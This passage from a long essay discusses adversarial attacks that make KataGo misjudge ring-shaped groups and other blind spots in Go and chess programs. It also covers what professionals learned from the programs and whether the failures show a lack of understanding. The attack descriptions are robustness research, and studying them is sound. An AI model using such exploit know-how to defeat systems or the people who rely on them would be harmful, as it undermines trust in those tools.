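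On the other reading, the program was slowly acquiring the idea. Attacks became less reliable, especially against deep search, and some of the new ones barely worked beyond 512 visits. The original adversary had improved suddenly after a few hundred days and then beat KataGo at almost any depth, whereas the bamboo-joint adversary stopped improving. (It might have had a late breakthrough too with more training, so its failure does not prove that the final victim was safe.)

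The most direct test of this reading is whether a retrained program defends better against a ring it has not trained against. In the nine-round experiment, the victims became steadily better at beating the double-cut adversary over the first four rounds, even though it had trained against a different network and was not used in the rounds. What they had learned therefore extended beyond the shapes they had practised on. They stopped improving against it after the fourth round, despite five more rounds of training against rings.

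That plateau makes it hard to believe that the networks were learning slowly but steadily, at least with this method. The retrained networks seem to have learned something about rings that resemble their training examples, which carried over to some other rings but not all. They still could not reliably tell safe rings from doomed ones, so they still lacked the concept, although the gap had narrowed.

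Tseng and colleagues set a higher standard, which they call human robustness. A program meets it if there is never a point in a game where an ordinary skilled player could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs came close to meeting this standard. In the later ring attacks, an amateur could usually save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it first. The comparison somewhat favors the human, however, because an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. Being told to look at a particular position is a useful hint, and without it the same player might have missed the danger in the middle of a long game.

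People also learn about rings under easier conditions than KataGo does. Someone can tell them in a sentence what to watch for, and they can check it by counting. KataGo gets only positions and results, and has to work out which of the many differences between two ring fights decided the outcome. This may explain why it learns slowly, but there were still things about rings it had failed to learn by the end of training.

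### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". The network still fails if the ring is large enough and the right combination of circumstances occurs. He doesn't think more examples will ever cover every case, because there are too many different fights.

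In the same interview, Wu gives another cause besides miscounted liberties. Players judge whether an eye is real partly by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in. The rule fails for a group that loops round on itself, as in a shape called the two-headed dragon, which lives even though both its eyes look false. Wu says that this confuses people too at first, but they usually pick it up quickly once someone explains it, while a network relies on seeing enough examples. If he is right, a program could learn to count such a group's liberties perfectly and still misjudge whether it is alive.

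The programs have also changed since the last published attacks. Tseng's group attacked the May 2024 network because it was the last and strongest of its size. KataGo's developers had just released a larger design, but using it would have required the attackers to rewrite part of their software. The update log of KataGo's public training run lists two more strong networks, from March and April 2026, which an outside contributor trained with support from the company ZhiziGo. The log contains no mention of rings. In the summer of 2026 KataGo moved to transformers, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, promised fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *Transformers are here*.

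KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversary beat it, so better reading in ordinary fights need not mean better judgement of rings. The change to transformers doesn't show that the weakness is gone either, because the one Tseng's team built also lost rings. KataGo's transformers are far stronger, but nobody appears to have published a test of a ring attack against them. Shin Jin-seo's wins in July 2026 weren't such a test, because he played ordinary, sound Go with a handicap. Until someone trains a new adversary against the current networks, the best evidence about them is Wu's judgement that most rings no longer fool KataGo but some still do.

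## Other positions that strong Go and chess programs misjudge

Go programmers knew of several weaknesses before anyone found the ring exploit. Wang and colleagues list them in an appendix that draws on discussions with David Wu. They judge that none of the others wins as reliably against such deep search without requiring an exact sequence of moves. The causes of these other weaknesses include long sequences that a program fails to read, miscounting, the structure of the whole board, and positions unlike those in training. Many mistakes have more than one cause.

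### Long sequences

A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. The defender's stone is in atari and has only one way to extend. The attacker then has only one way to put it back in atari, and the position repeats one step further along the diagonal. The attacker captures the whole chain if it runs into the edge of the board or more of the attacker's stones. If it reaches one of the defender's own stones, the defender escapes, and the attacker usually has too many weak stones to save.

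Go programs of many designs misread ladders, especially early in training, and some still do with thousands of visits per move. People find ladders easy because nearly every move is forced, so they can trace the diagonal across the board and see what lies at the end. A program needs at least 40 visits along a single line to read a 40-move ladder, and the search may spend those visits elsewhere if the network misjudges the early moves.

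Wu solved the problem in KataGo by writing a separate routine that reads ladders and passes the result to the network as part of its input. KataGo's skill with ladders is therefore poor evidence that its network has learned to read them. Wang's team points out that such a fix also requires a programmer who already knows about the weakness and can write code for it.

No such code helps with a position that the team built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones, with a large white group to their right. Black can always win by a simple pairing rule. If White plays in the gap between two columns, Black answers in the same gap and connects them. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two columns that are still apart. Once all the columns are joined, they surround the white group, and Black can capture it.

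When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost 40 per cent of the games as Black. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trouble is the number of times Black has to respond correctly. After one missed reply, White can fill both empty points in a gap and break through. Even a low error rate adds up over a long sequence. If Black answered each threat correctly 95 per cent of the time and White made ten threats, Black would get through all of them with a probability of

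$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The ten threats are invented, but the calculation shows how a program could find most of the right replies and still lose this often. A person who has seen the rule doesn't need to find each reply separately, but KataGo has no way to adopt a rule for the rest of the game, so it has to choose the connecting move again each time. However, the board looks nothing like a real game, and a single position isn't enough to separate the effect of its length from that of its strangeness.

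AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its only loss to him, because it misread a sequence. Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between black stones in the centre at move 78. DeepMind said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000, so its search had barely explored the move. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. The value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

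AlphaGo's delay resembles KataGo's late reaction to a doomed ring of stones, but its mistake is much weaker evidence against understanding, because a strong player can miss a brilliant move without lacking any concept. Professionals watching the game had not expected move 78 either, and a novice could not have punished AlphaGo's reply.

### Counting

Programs have occasionally failed to detect that one side could capture a very large group on the next move. The known cases arose in slightly unusual positions, but they required no long reading, and an intermediate player would have judged them correctly. KataGo's hand-coded liberty inputs help, but this fix is less complete than the one for ladders, since the ring adversary's early attacks on large groups still worked when KataGo did not search.

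Liberties also cause trouble for LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them in words. Its developers built the seven-billion-parameter model by training Qwen2.5, a general model, on expert Go knowledge. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, trained it further on Go terms, winning chances and human commentary, then tested whether it could recognise atari.

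They made 1,000 minimal pairs from professional games. In the first position of each pair, a move puts an enemy group in atari. In the second, one stone stands on a different point, which gives the group an extra liberty, so the same move is no longer atari. The model classified the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6 per cent of the pairs, whereas tossing a coin for each answer would get both right in about 25 per cent. In 58.1 per cent of the pairs, the model labelled the move as atari both times.

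The model correctly classified a second, unrelated move as not atari in both positions in 91.8 per cent of the pairs, so it was not just guessing. It seems to have learned what the surroundings of an atari usually look like without counting the remaining liberties. Its accuracy was also lower for larger groups, falling from 69.8 per cent for two stones to 58 per cent for five or more.

The model was more likely to choose a bad move when it had wrongly labelled that move as atari. In the second position of each pair, the supposed atari was a bad move, and a move elsewhere was much better. When the model clearly preferred one of the two, it chose the bad move 90.8 per cent of the time if it had labelled that move as atari and 50 per cent of the time if it had not. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label caused the preference.

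These results show how a minimal pair can expose a missing concept that an ordinary accuracy score would partly hide. They don't show whether KataGo understands atari, because KataGo receives the board as a grid, receives the relevant liberty counts as input and checks its moves by search, and LoGos does none of these things. The results also come from one small model, so they don't show how well larger language models would do.

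### The structure of the whole board

Chess programs can misjudge fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the opponent cannot make progress despite having more material. The game is a draw, but a program that goes by the value of the pieces will evaluate it as a win for the stronger side.

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed an extreme example to learn more about what is unique to the human brain. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's queen and rooks cannot move because other black pieces fill every square around them. All three bishops stand on dark squares, and because bishops move diagonally, they can never reach or attack a light square. The white pawns are all on light squares, so White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another for the rest of the game.

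More search helps less with a fortress than with a ring, because a fortress has no capture for the search to find. The game ends only when a position has occurred three times or 50 moves by each side have passed without a capture or pawn move, and Black keeps all the extra pieces until then.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions of this kind, including two by Penrose, many variations on them and several other fortresses. A program passed if its evaluation after searching was close to the true result. A version of AlphaZero that they trained at full length passed on about 45 per cent of the positions, with 100 million simulations for each. Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs, reached about 57 per cent with 20 minutes per position. Crystal, a variant of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, reached 58 per cent. The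 special code made more difference at two minutes per position, when Crystal passed on 54 per cent and Stockfish on 42 per cent.

Some of the variations work much like minimal pairs. When the researchers left Black with only one of the three bishops in Penrose's position, an online version of Stockfish correctly rated the position a draw. With two bishops, it rated the position as winning for Black, although the second bishop is as useless as the first. Zahavy and colleagues suspect that the program misjudges these positions once the difference in material passes some threshold. The online version does not run at full strength, so a deeper search might correct some of these errors.

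To find out what makes the positions hard, the team trained AlphaZero on a smaller scale, and it solved only 3.6 per cent of them. When they trained it again with half of its self-play games starting from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96 per cent. They also trained it on 36 of the positions and tested it on 17 others chosen at random, some of them variations of the training positions, and it solved 15. But when they held back one of Penrose's two positions and all its variations, it solved only 2 of 17.

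AlphaZero had therefore learned to judge fortresses that resembled its examples, but hardly any of this carried over to a fortress with a different structure. KataGo's retraining on rings gave a similar result, though somewhat more carried over. Zahavy and colleagues stress that computers are capable of handling these positions, and attribute the failures to the difficulty of judging positions unlike those in training and of exploring enough alternatives. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, since chess players composed or selected these positions specifically to trick computers.

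A program trained by self-play can recognise at least some fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, used one of the paper's transformer networks and drew against Stockfish by building a fortress in a lost position. Stockfish's score in its own favour stayed above +3, which normally means a winning chance of over 99 per cent, for more than 100 moves. At one point it searched 11 billion positions and still gave a score of +7. The paper's largest network gave a 76 per cent chance of a draw in the same position and a probability of 92.8 per cent to the only drawing move.

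The same network also passed an informal minimal-pair test. In one position, Black can advance a pawn and trap a white rook, and the network preferred this move, giving it a probability of 37 per cent. When Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn that the trap depends on, the move's probability fell to under 5 per cent. The network's estimate of Black's winning chances also fell, from 40 to 17 per cent, even though White had one pawn fewer. The network was responding to a relevant change, whereas KataGo's judgement of a ring varies with an irrelevant feature. Monroe and Chalmers chose these examples to illustrate the network's strengths, so they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

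*Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela Chess Zero has adopted a later version of the transformer design and become considerably stronger. The developers of Stockfish say that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions because its search adjusts its evaluations according to patterns it finds along the way. They also say that version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. Fortresses decide few games, so a gain in overall strength does not show how much better a program has become at judging them.

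### Positions unlike those in training

Training hardly covered the remaining examples, which otherwise have little in common. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues built an attacker that won most of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, even when the replica used 800 visits per move. Wang's team estimates that, with that much search, the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

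Like the passing exploit against KataGo, the attack relies on dead stones that are still on the board at the end. The attacker waits until the board is almost full and passes after the replica has passed. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that human players would have given the game to AlphaZero. They guess that similar boards appeared only at the very start of the network's training, and that it later stopped evaluating them as lost.

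Search did not reliably correct this mistake. The replica's policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not explore it until the end of the game. Once the search explored a pass, the value network rated it as a certain win, and the pass received many visits. In one case further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but the program plays the move with the most visits, and by then the pass had too many for another move to overtake.

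The same method had little success in chess. It beat an early version of the team's chess program but none with at least twice as much training. This is weak evidence that chess programs are safer. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed against the later versions because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program was also fairly weak and could not beat Stockfish above level 5, even with search.

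Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched directly for positions that programs misjudge, without training an attacker. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one stone of each colour where it made no difference. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check whether the winning chances had stayed the same. In one example, KataGo had been about to kill a large white group. After the researchers added two useless stones, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the group live.

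They searched 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games for at least one position in which KataGo would switch to a losing move:

| KataGo's visits | Games with such a position, one added stone | Games with such a position, up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A typical game had about 600,000 altered positions, and a game counted toward these figures if there was one bad move among them, so the figures are not error rates. KataGo also used too few visits to be superhuman.

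Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked a sample of 100 examples. In 90 per cent of cases, they quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. Once they were shown the better move, they could also confirm every mistake a network had made without search. They could confirm only 70 per cent of the mistakes made with search, because those were subtler.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's input includes the latest moves, so an added stone makes it look as if KataGo has just wasted a turn. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could also win much more easily, for example by making it resign. Lan and colleagues concede that they could not steer a real game into the positions they found.

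Their own results suggest that the false history causes many of the mistakes. They noticed that the networks relied too heavily on the last move, and tried averaging KataGo's output for the actual order of moves with its output for a different order. The share of games in which one stone was enough fell from 84 to 58 per cent, and with up to two stones from 100 to 89 per cent. Whether KataGo recognises that it can kill a large group should not depend on the order of moves, so this is a weakness. But the weakness is in how the network uses the move history, and KataGo might judge the same position correctly if it came up naturally.

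In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compared evaluations of chess positions that must have the same value. For example, if a position has no pawns and neither king can castle, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change its value. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. A program that gives two very different evaluations must be wrong at least once, even if nobody knows the correct value.

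Leela Chess Zero, searching 400 positions per evaluation, was nearly always consistent. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, turning or mirroring the board changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 artificial positions without pawns. Playing a forced move changed it by that much in about 0.01 per cent of 400,000 positions from real games. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. Its estimate fell to zero after the move.

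Searching eight times as much made such inconsistencies 3 to 6.6 times rarer. Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm that repeatedly altered the positions to increase the disagreement, and it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Stockfish, which searches and evaluates positions differently, also failed every type of test at least occasionally.

The method proves that Leela makes mistakes that a novice could detect, but not that it lacks a particular concept. The failures are rare and scattered, and Fluri and colleagues found no feature that reliably produces them the way a closed ring does in Go.

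## New strategies that people have learned from game programs

The kind of Go program that loses ring-shaped groups of stones to adversarial attacks has also changed how professionals play. Opening patterns are better evidence of this than AlphaGo's famous move 37, because they recur in thousands of games and strong players have good reason to drop the ones that don't work. Move 37 is hard to learn from because the position will not come up again.

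### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

Players usually begin in the corners, where territory takes the fewest stones to surround. A popular first move is the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges. A stone there claims the corner quickly but leaves room underneath for the opponent to play on the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner, and make a living group.

Suppose White invades a corner where Black has a stone on the 4-4 point. Black blocks on one side and White extends along the other. A few moves later, White has a small territory and Black has a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The wall doesn't surround any territory yet, but it will help Black in later fights and may become the border of a much larger territory. Teachers used to say that on a nearly empty board the wall was worth far more than the corner, so students learned to delay the invasion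 until other stones nearby had reduced the wall's value.

Around the beginning of 2017, new versions of AlphaGo started to invade at the 3-3 point very early in the game, and other strong programs did the same. They also left out part of the usual sequence, in which White, the invader, played along the second line and Black's replies made Black's wall solid. If White omits those moves, the wall keeps some weak points and White can play elsewhere sooner. The programs rated the result as roughly even, which implied that people had been overvaluing the wall.

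Professionals now treat the early invasion as an ordinary opening move. MIT FutureTech's *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* summarises a study of 69,974 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The study found that players significantly changed both their first move and their first invasion in each corner once they could learn from a strong program.

The invasion is one of many corner sequences that Go players call joseki. People refined them over centuries so that neither side comes out ahead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes an account by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, of how AlphaGo Zero learned them. Over 40 days of self-play, the program found the joseki that people used, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals then studied and adopted.

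After losing to AlphaGo, Ke Jie said that computers had shown people to be "completely wrong" about Go (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). But people had been right about a good deal if AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the human joseki before replacing some of them.

### Professional moves before and after superhuman programs

To measure the effect on human play, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position KataGo chose its own best move, and the researchers compared the winning chances after that move with the chances after the move the professional had played. With both chances in per cent, the quality of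 the human decision was

$$100 - (w_{\text{KataGo}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's move gives 51 per cent, the decision scores 96.

They measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their database, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game whose first new move is move 10 scores 50, and one whose first new move is move 20 scores 40.

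The quality of human players' decisions changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty rose too, even though the growing number of recorded games makes it harder each year to play something new early in the game. The two increases were connected, in that new moves improved more than others. Before the programs arrived, a move that made a game differ from every earlier recorded game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which left new moves only about 0.1 points worse on average.

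The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, and a natural experiment in South Korea supports this. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes research in which professionals who had no access to the new programs during their military service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The same review reports that move quality stayed fairly stable until the first free program of this kind came out in early 2017, about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off, with younger players gaining considerably more. Professionals seem to have learned much less from AlphaGo's published games than from having a program they could consult at home.

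KataGo is one of the programs that people study, and it also scores their moves. The rise in quality is therefore strictly a rise in agreement with KataGo's evaluations, and if players copied one of its mistakes, their scores would go up. Its errors about rings hardly matter here, because large rings in danger are so rare, and it evaluates ordinary openings far better than any person does.

### Better play or better memory

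Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorising programs' moves, without learning why they are good. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and when they looked only at moves played immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games already differed from every earlier game by move 21. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had been played before 2016.

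The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale found none of these tests convincing, arguing in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that they suit chess better than Go. Chess players memorise positions of the whole board, so a new position forces them to think. Go players memorise sequences for one corner, and early in the game the corners barely affect one another. The critic cites a practice game whose position no longer appeared in a database of 80,000 games by move 7, though both players were still following memorised sequences at move 36. Early positions also often offer more than ten moves of nearly equal value. Players know many of these moves and the replies to them, so a move other than the program's first choice may still be one that both players have prepared for.

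The critic's main objection is about the later part of the game. An earlier study with a very similar measure found improvement only up to about move 60, and a game that neither player resigns lasts around 240 moves. In a typical tournament game, the critic makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60, and these usually matter less than later ones. If professionals had understood what they were copying, they should also play better after their preparation runs out. The critic concludes that programs have had little effect on human performance.

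This objection is strong against the claim that players absorbed the programs' way of thinking. Most of the tests for memorisation treat a new board as a new problem, and the example shows why it often isn't. The objection is less convincing as proof that later play has stayed the same, because a measure based on winning chances could miss a real improvement in later moves. In a close opening, one point can change the winning chances a great deal. In the critic's own appendix, a home computer gives White a 60 per cent chance on an empty board with a komi of 7.5 and 44 per cent with 6.5. Late in a game one side is usually well ahead, so a mistake of the same size barely changes its chances. Counting lost points would be a fairer test.

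Commenters on *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a LessWrong post that makes the same argument about move 60, offered other explanations. One suggested that the opening may be where people have had the most to learn from programs. Another compared studying with a program to reading a mathematical proof, because players can recognise a good move when a program shows it to them without learning to find such moves themselves. On either view, players have gained something from the programs, but less than the opening figures suggest.

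### Fewer patterns, and many of them new

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study that MIT FutureTech summarised, looks directly at corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most common pattern after programs became available had almost never appeared before, and its share soon rose to 18.7 per cent. Four of the five most common patterns in the new period had previously been rare. According to a program's evaluations, the new patterns also left the two players more evenly matched, which is the purpose of a joseki.

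Players also converged on fewer patterns. For about 15 years the four most common had made up 8 to 13 per cent of those played, but their share rose to 37 per cent. The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better at working out why a program's suggestion is good and how to continue from it. More thorough preparation by top players would produce the same figures. Professionals now spend less time on these patterns during a game and more on the later stages, as one would expect if they had prepared the patterns beforehand.

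The findings of greater novelty and less diversity are compatible because the two studies counted different things. Two players can combine a few familiar corner patterns into a board position that nobody has seen before. The early rise in novelty is therefore weaker evidence of human inventiveness than it appears.

Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports that Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, complains that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. Many players told the same outlet that the first 50 moves of a game are often exactly what a program suggests. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo matches the program's choices more than 37 per cent of the time. That figure alone is poor evidence of copying, because about 40 per cent of the opening moves in Shin and colleagues' database, which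 goes back to 1950, matched KataGo's first choice. The change over time is better evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite a replay of 300 years of human games in which agreement with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero had long been increasing and then climbed steeply from 2017.

The effect looks smaller over four centuries. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly through their first two moves. The amount by which the mix of openings changed from one period to the next spiked in 2018 but returned to its earlier level within a few years. A few rare openings came back after the programs arrived, including one in which White answers a stone on the 4-4 point by taking the 3-3 point in an empty corner, but no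 new families of openings appeared. By contrast, young Japanese professionals tried many new openings in the early 1930s, though most later died out.

Beheim's result is compatible with a large change in corner play, because his main measure covers only the first two moves. Those moves show which corner points the players choose, but the 3-3 invasion comes later. He also compared the first 50 moves of games, but the groups he found depended mostly on the first three moves. His work does correct Ke Jie's remark, because it shows that programs that learned without human games settled on much the same openings that people had reached by the late twentieth century. The programs led people to revise their knowledge of the opening, but most of it held up.

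### More complicated middle games

The opening is the easiest part of the game to copy. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond it and measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. For each position, the researchers had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point. They then added a stone at a random empty point, repeated the prediction, and noted which groups and disputed areas changed together. After doing this several times per position, they combined the links into a table and calculated its largest eigenvalue, which they call strategic tension. It is high when one move can affect many groups and areas at once.

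Tension over the first 200 moves of professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Games played by Leela Zero had slightly more tension than those of modern professionals. The rise is unlikely to be due to players generally improving, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting at close quarters, whereas professionals and strong programs leave several distant areas unsettled at once.

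The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's match, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so something else must have started it. The later peak fits better with players learning from programs. But the study mainly shows that people now play more complicated games, although its title claims that they learned to handle complexity. Cerioli and colleagues counted errors that cost more than three points in positions where either side could still win. Recent professionals made almost none in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to between 5 and 10 per cent in the middle game and approached 15 per cent around moves 170 to 190. The researchers did not make the same count for professionals before 2016, so the study cannot show whether people had become better at such positions.

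Whatever they have learned from Go programs, professionals are still much weaker than the programs. Lantz reports that FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its casual online games against professionals who receive two handicap stones.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

Studies of game records cannot separate what people learned from what they memorised. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) examined this difference more directly in chess. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero, taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and then tested the grandmasters on new positions.

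The method starts from AlphaZero's search. In a given position the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the preferred line and along a rejected one, and looked for a direction in those activations that separates the two. If $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the rejected line, the direction $v$ has to satisfy

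$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step. The method also favours a $v$ with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information. Schut and colleagues treat each such direction as a candidate concept, meaning something that AlphaZero's good plans increase and its rejected plans do not. The condition is reversed for plans whose purpose is to avoid something. To find difficult ideas, they used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

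The next stage tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that fit the concept and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on others. For a concept to count as useful, training on its positions had to help more on the unseen ones than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did.

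The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in the network's activations, first on AlphaZero's games and then on human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. This tests only indirectly whether people know an idea, because a familiar theme could pass if it was rare in the sample of grandmaster games.

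An opening position illustrates one of the surviving ideas that the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster who saw this position chose the natural move, which develops White's bishop to a good square straight away. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, and then retreats the bishop to that same square. The benefit comes several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose.

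Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The second set of puzzles was new to them, so they could not have improved by remembering answers. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

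With only four people and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, chance could account for much of the improvement. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation, so the gain is less certain than they report. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

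The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions, so the four grandmasters may have learned only to expect a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely because these players look for such moves all the time. They did make the equivalent comparison when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, so the evidence that specific concepts were learned is stronger for the programs than for the people.

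Even so, the experiment adds evidence that the Go records lack, because world champions missed most of these moves at first and, after brief study, found more of them in positions they had not seen. Along with the new joseki, this is good evidence that game programs have found strong strategies that are new to people, and that experts can learn some of them. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and the researchers had trouble describing what the examples of a concept had in common.

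None of this shows how AlphaZero arrived at its strategies. The extraction method starts from lines that the search already prefers, and those lines could share a feature whether AlphaZero had grasped a principle or training had merely reinforced whatever won. Silver, as quoted by Dharna and colleagues, describes self-play as constantly trying new things and keeping those that work, until millions of small discoveries add up to a large one. He calls this process creative, but his description also fits the view that the program succeeds by trial and error.

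## Does the failure show a lack of understanding?

Professionals have learned new openings from programs that can still lose a ring of stones to a plan a beginner would see through. To some commentators, the lost rings suggest that these programs never understood Go at all. Their reasoning amounts to the following argument:

1. A player who understands capture can tell whether a large ring of stones is safe.
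2. KataGo cannot tell whether a large ring of stones is safe.
3. Therefore KataGo does not understand capture.
4. Nobody can understand Go without understanding capture.
5. Therefore KataGo does not understand Go.

The conclusions follow from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise. Good evidence supports the premise that KataGo cannot judge rings, at least for the networks that researchers have attacked. In the minimal pairs, closing a ring changed KataGo's evaluation although nothing that mattered in the game had changed. "Cannot" is a little strong, since deep search corrects some of these misjudgments and the retrained networks judge most rings correctly, but the conclusions still follow if KataGo cannot judge rings reliably.

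The claim that anyone who understands capture can judge a ring is harder to defend. Some ring fights are difficult for everybody, and a strong player who is short of time may misjudge an easy one. The claim is plausible only when simple counting is enough to determine the ring's fate and the player has time to count.

The claim that KataGo does not understand capture is fair only for some large rings of stones. KataGo's ordinary program code applies the rule of capture perfectly, removing a ring whenever the search fills its last liberty. The network has the harder task of predicting, many moves ahead, which groups the opponent will be able to capture. It does this better than any professional for ordinary groups, but worse than a beginner for these rings.

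The evidence directly supports the narrow conclusion that KataGo lacks a concept it needs to tell safe rings from doomed ones. The broader conclusion that it does not understand Go also requires assuming that such a gap undermines the program's other abilities.

### What the commentators concluded

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the first paper on the exploits, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) that the apparently superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory", because they may fail in situations unlike their training data. He also wrote that machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. By that definition, KataGo's intelligence depends on the opponent, because it beats practically everyone except players who know the trick. "Illusory"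 is too strong, because KataGo really does outplay people who play ordinary Go. Russell also told the senators that an average human player could beat such programs, but Pelrine, whose wins are the best documented, was close to the top of the amateur scale.

In *David beats Go-liath*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus came closer to the broad conclusion. He wrote that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on massive data. He took Pelrine's wins as a reminder that we can never be sure such systems can extend what they know to novel circumstances. He added that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers in a network and does not imply conceptual depth.

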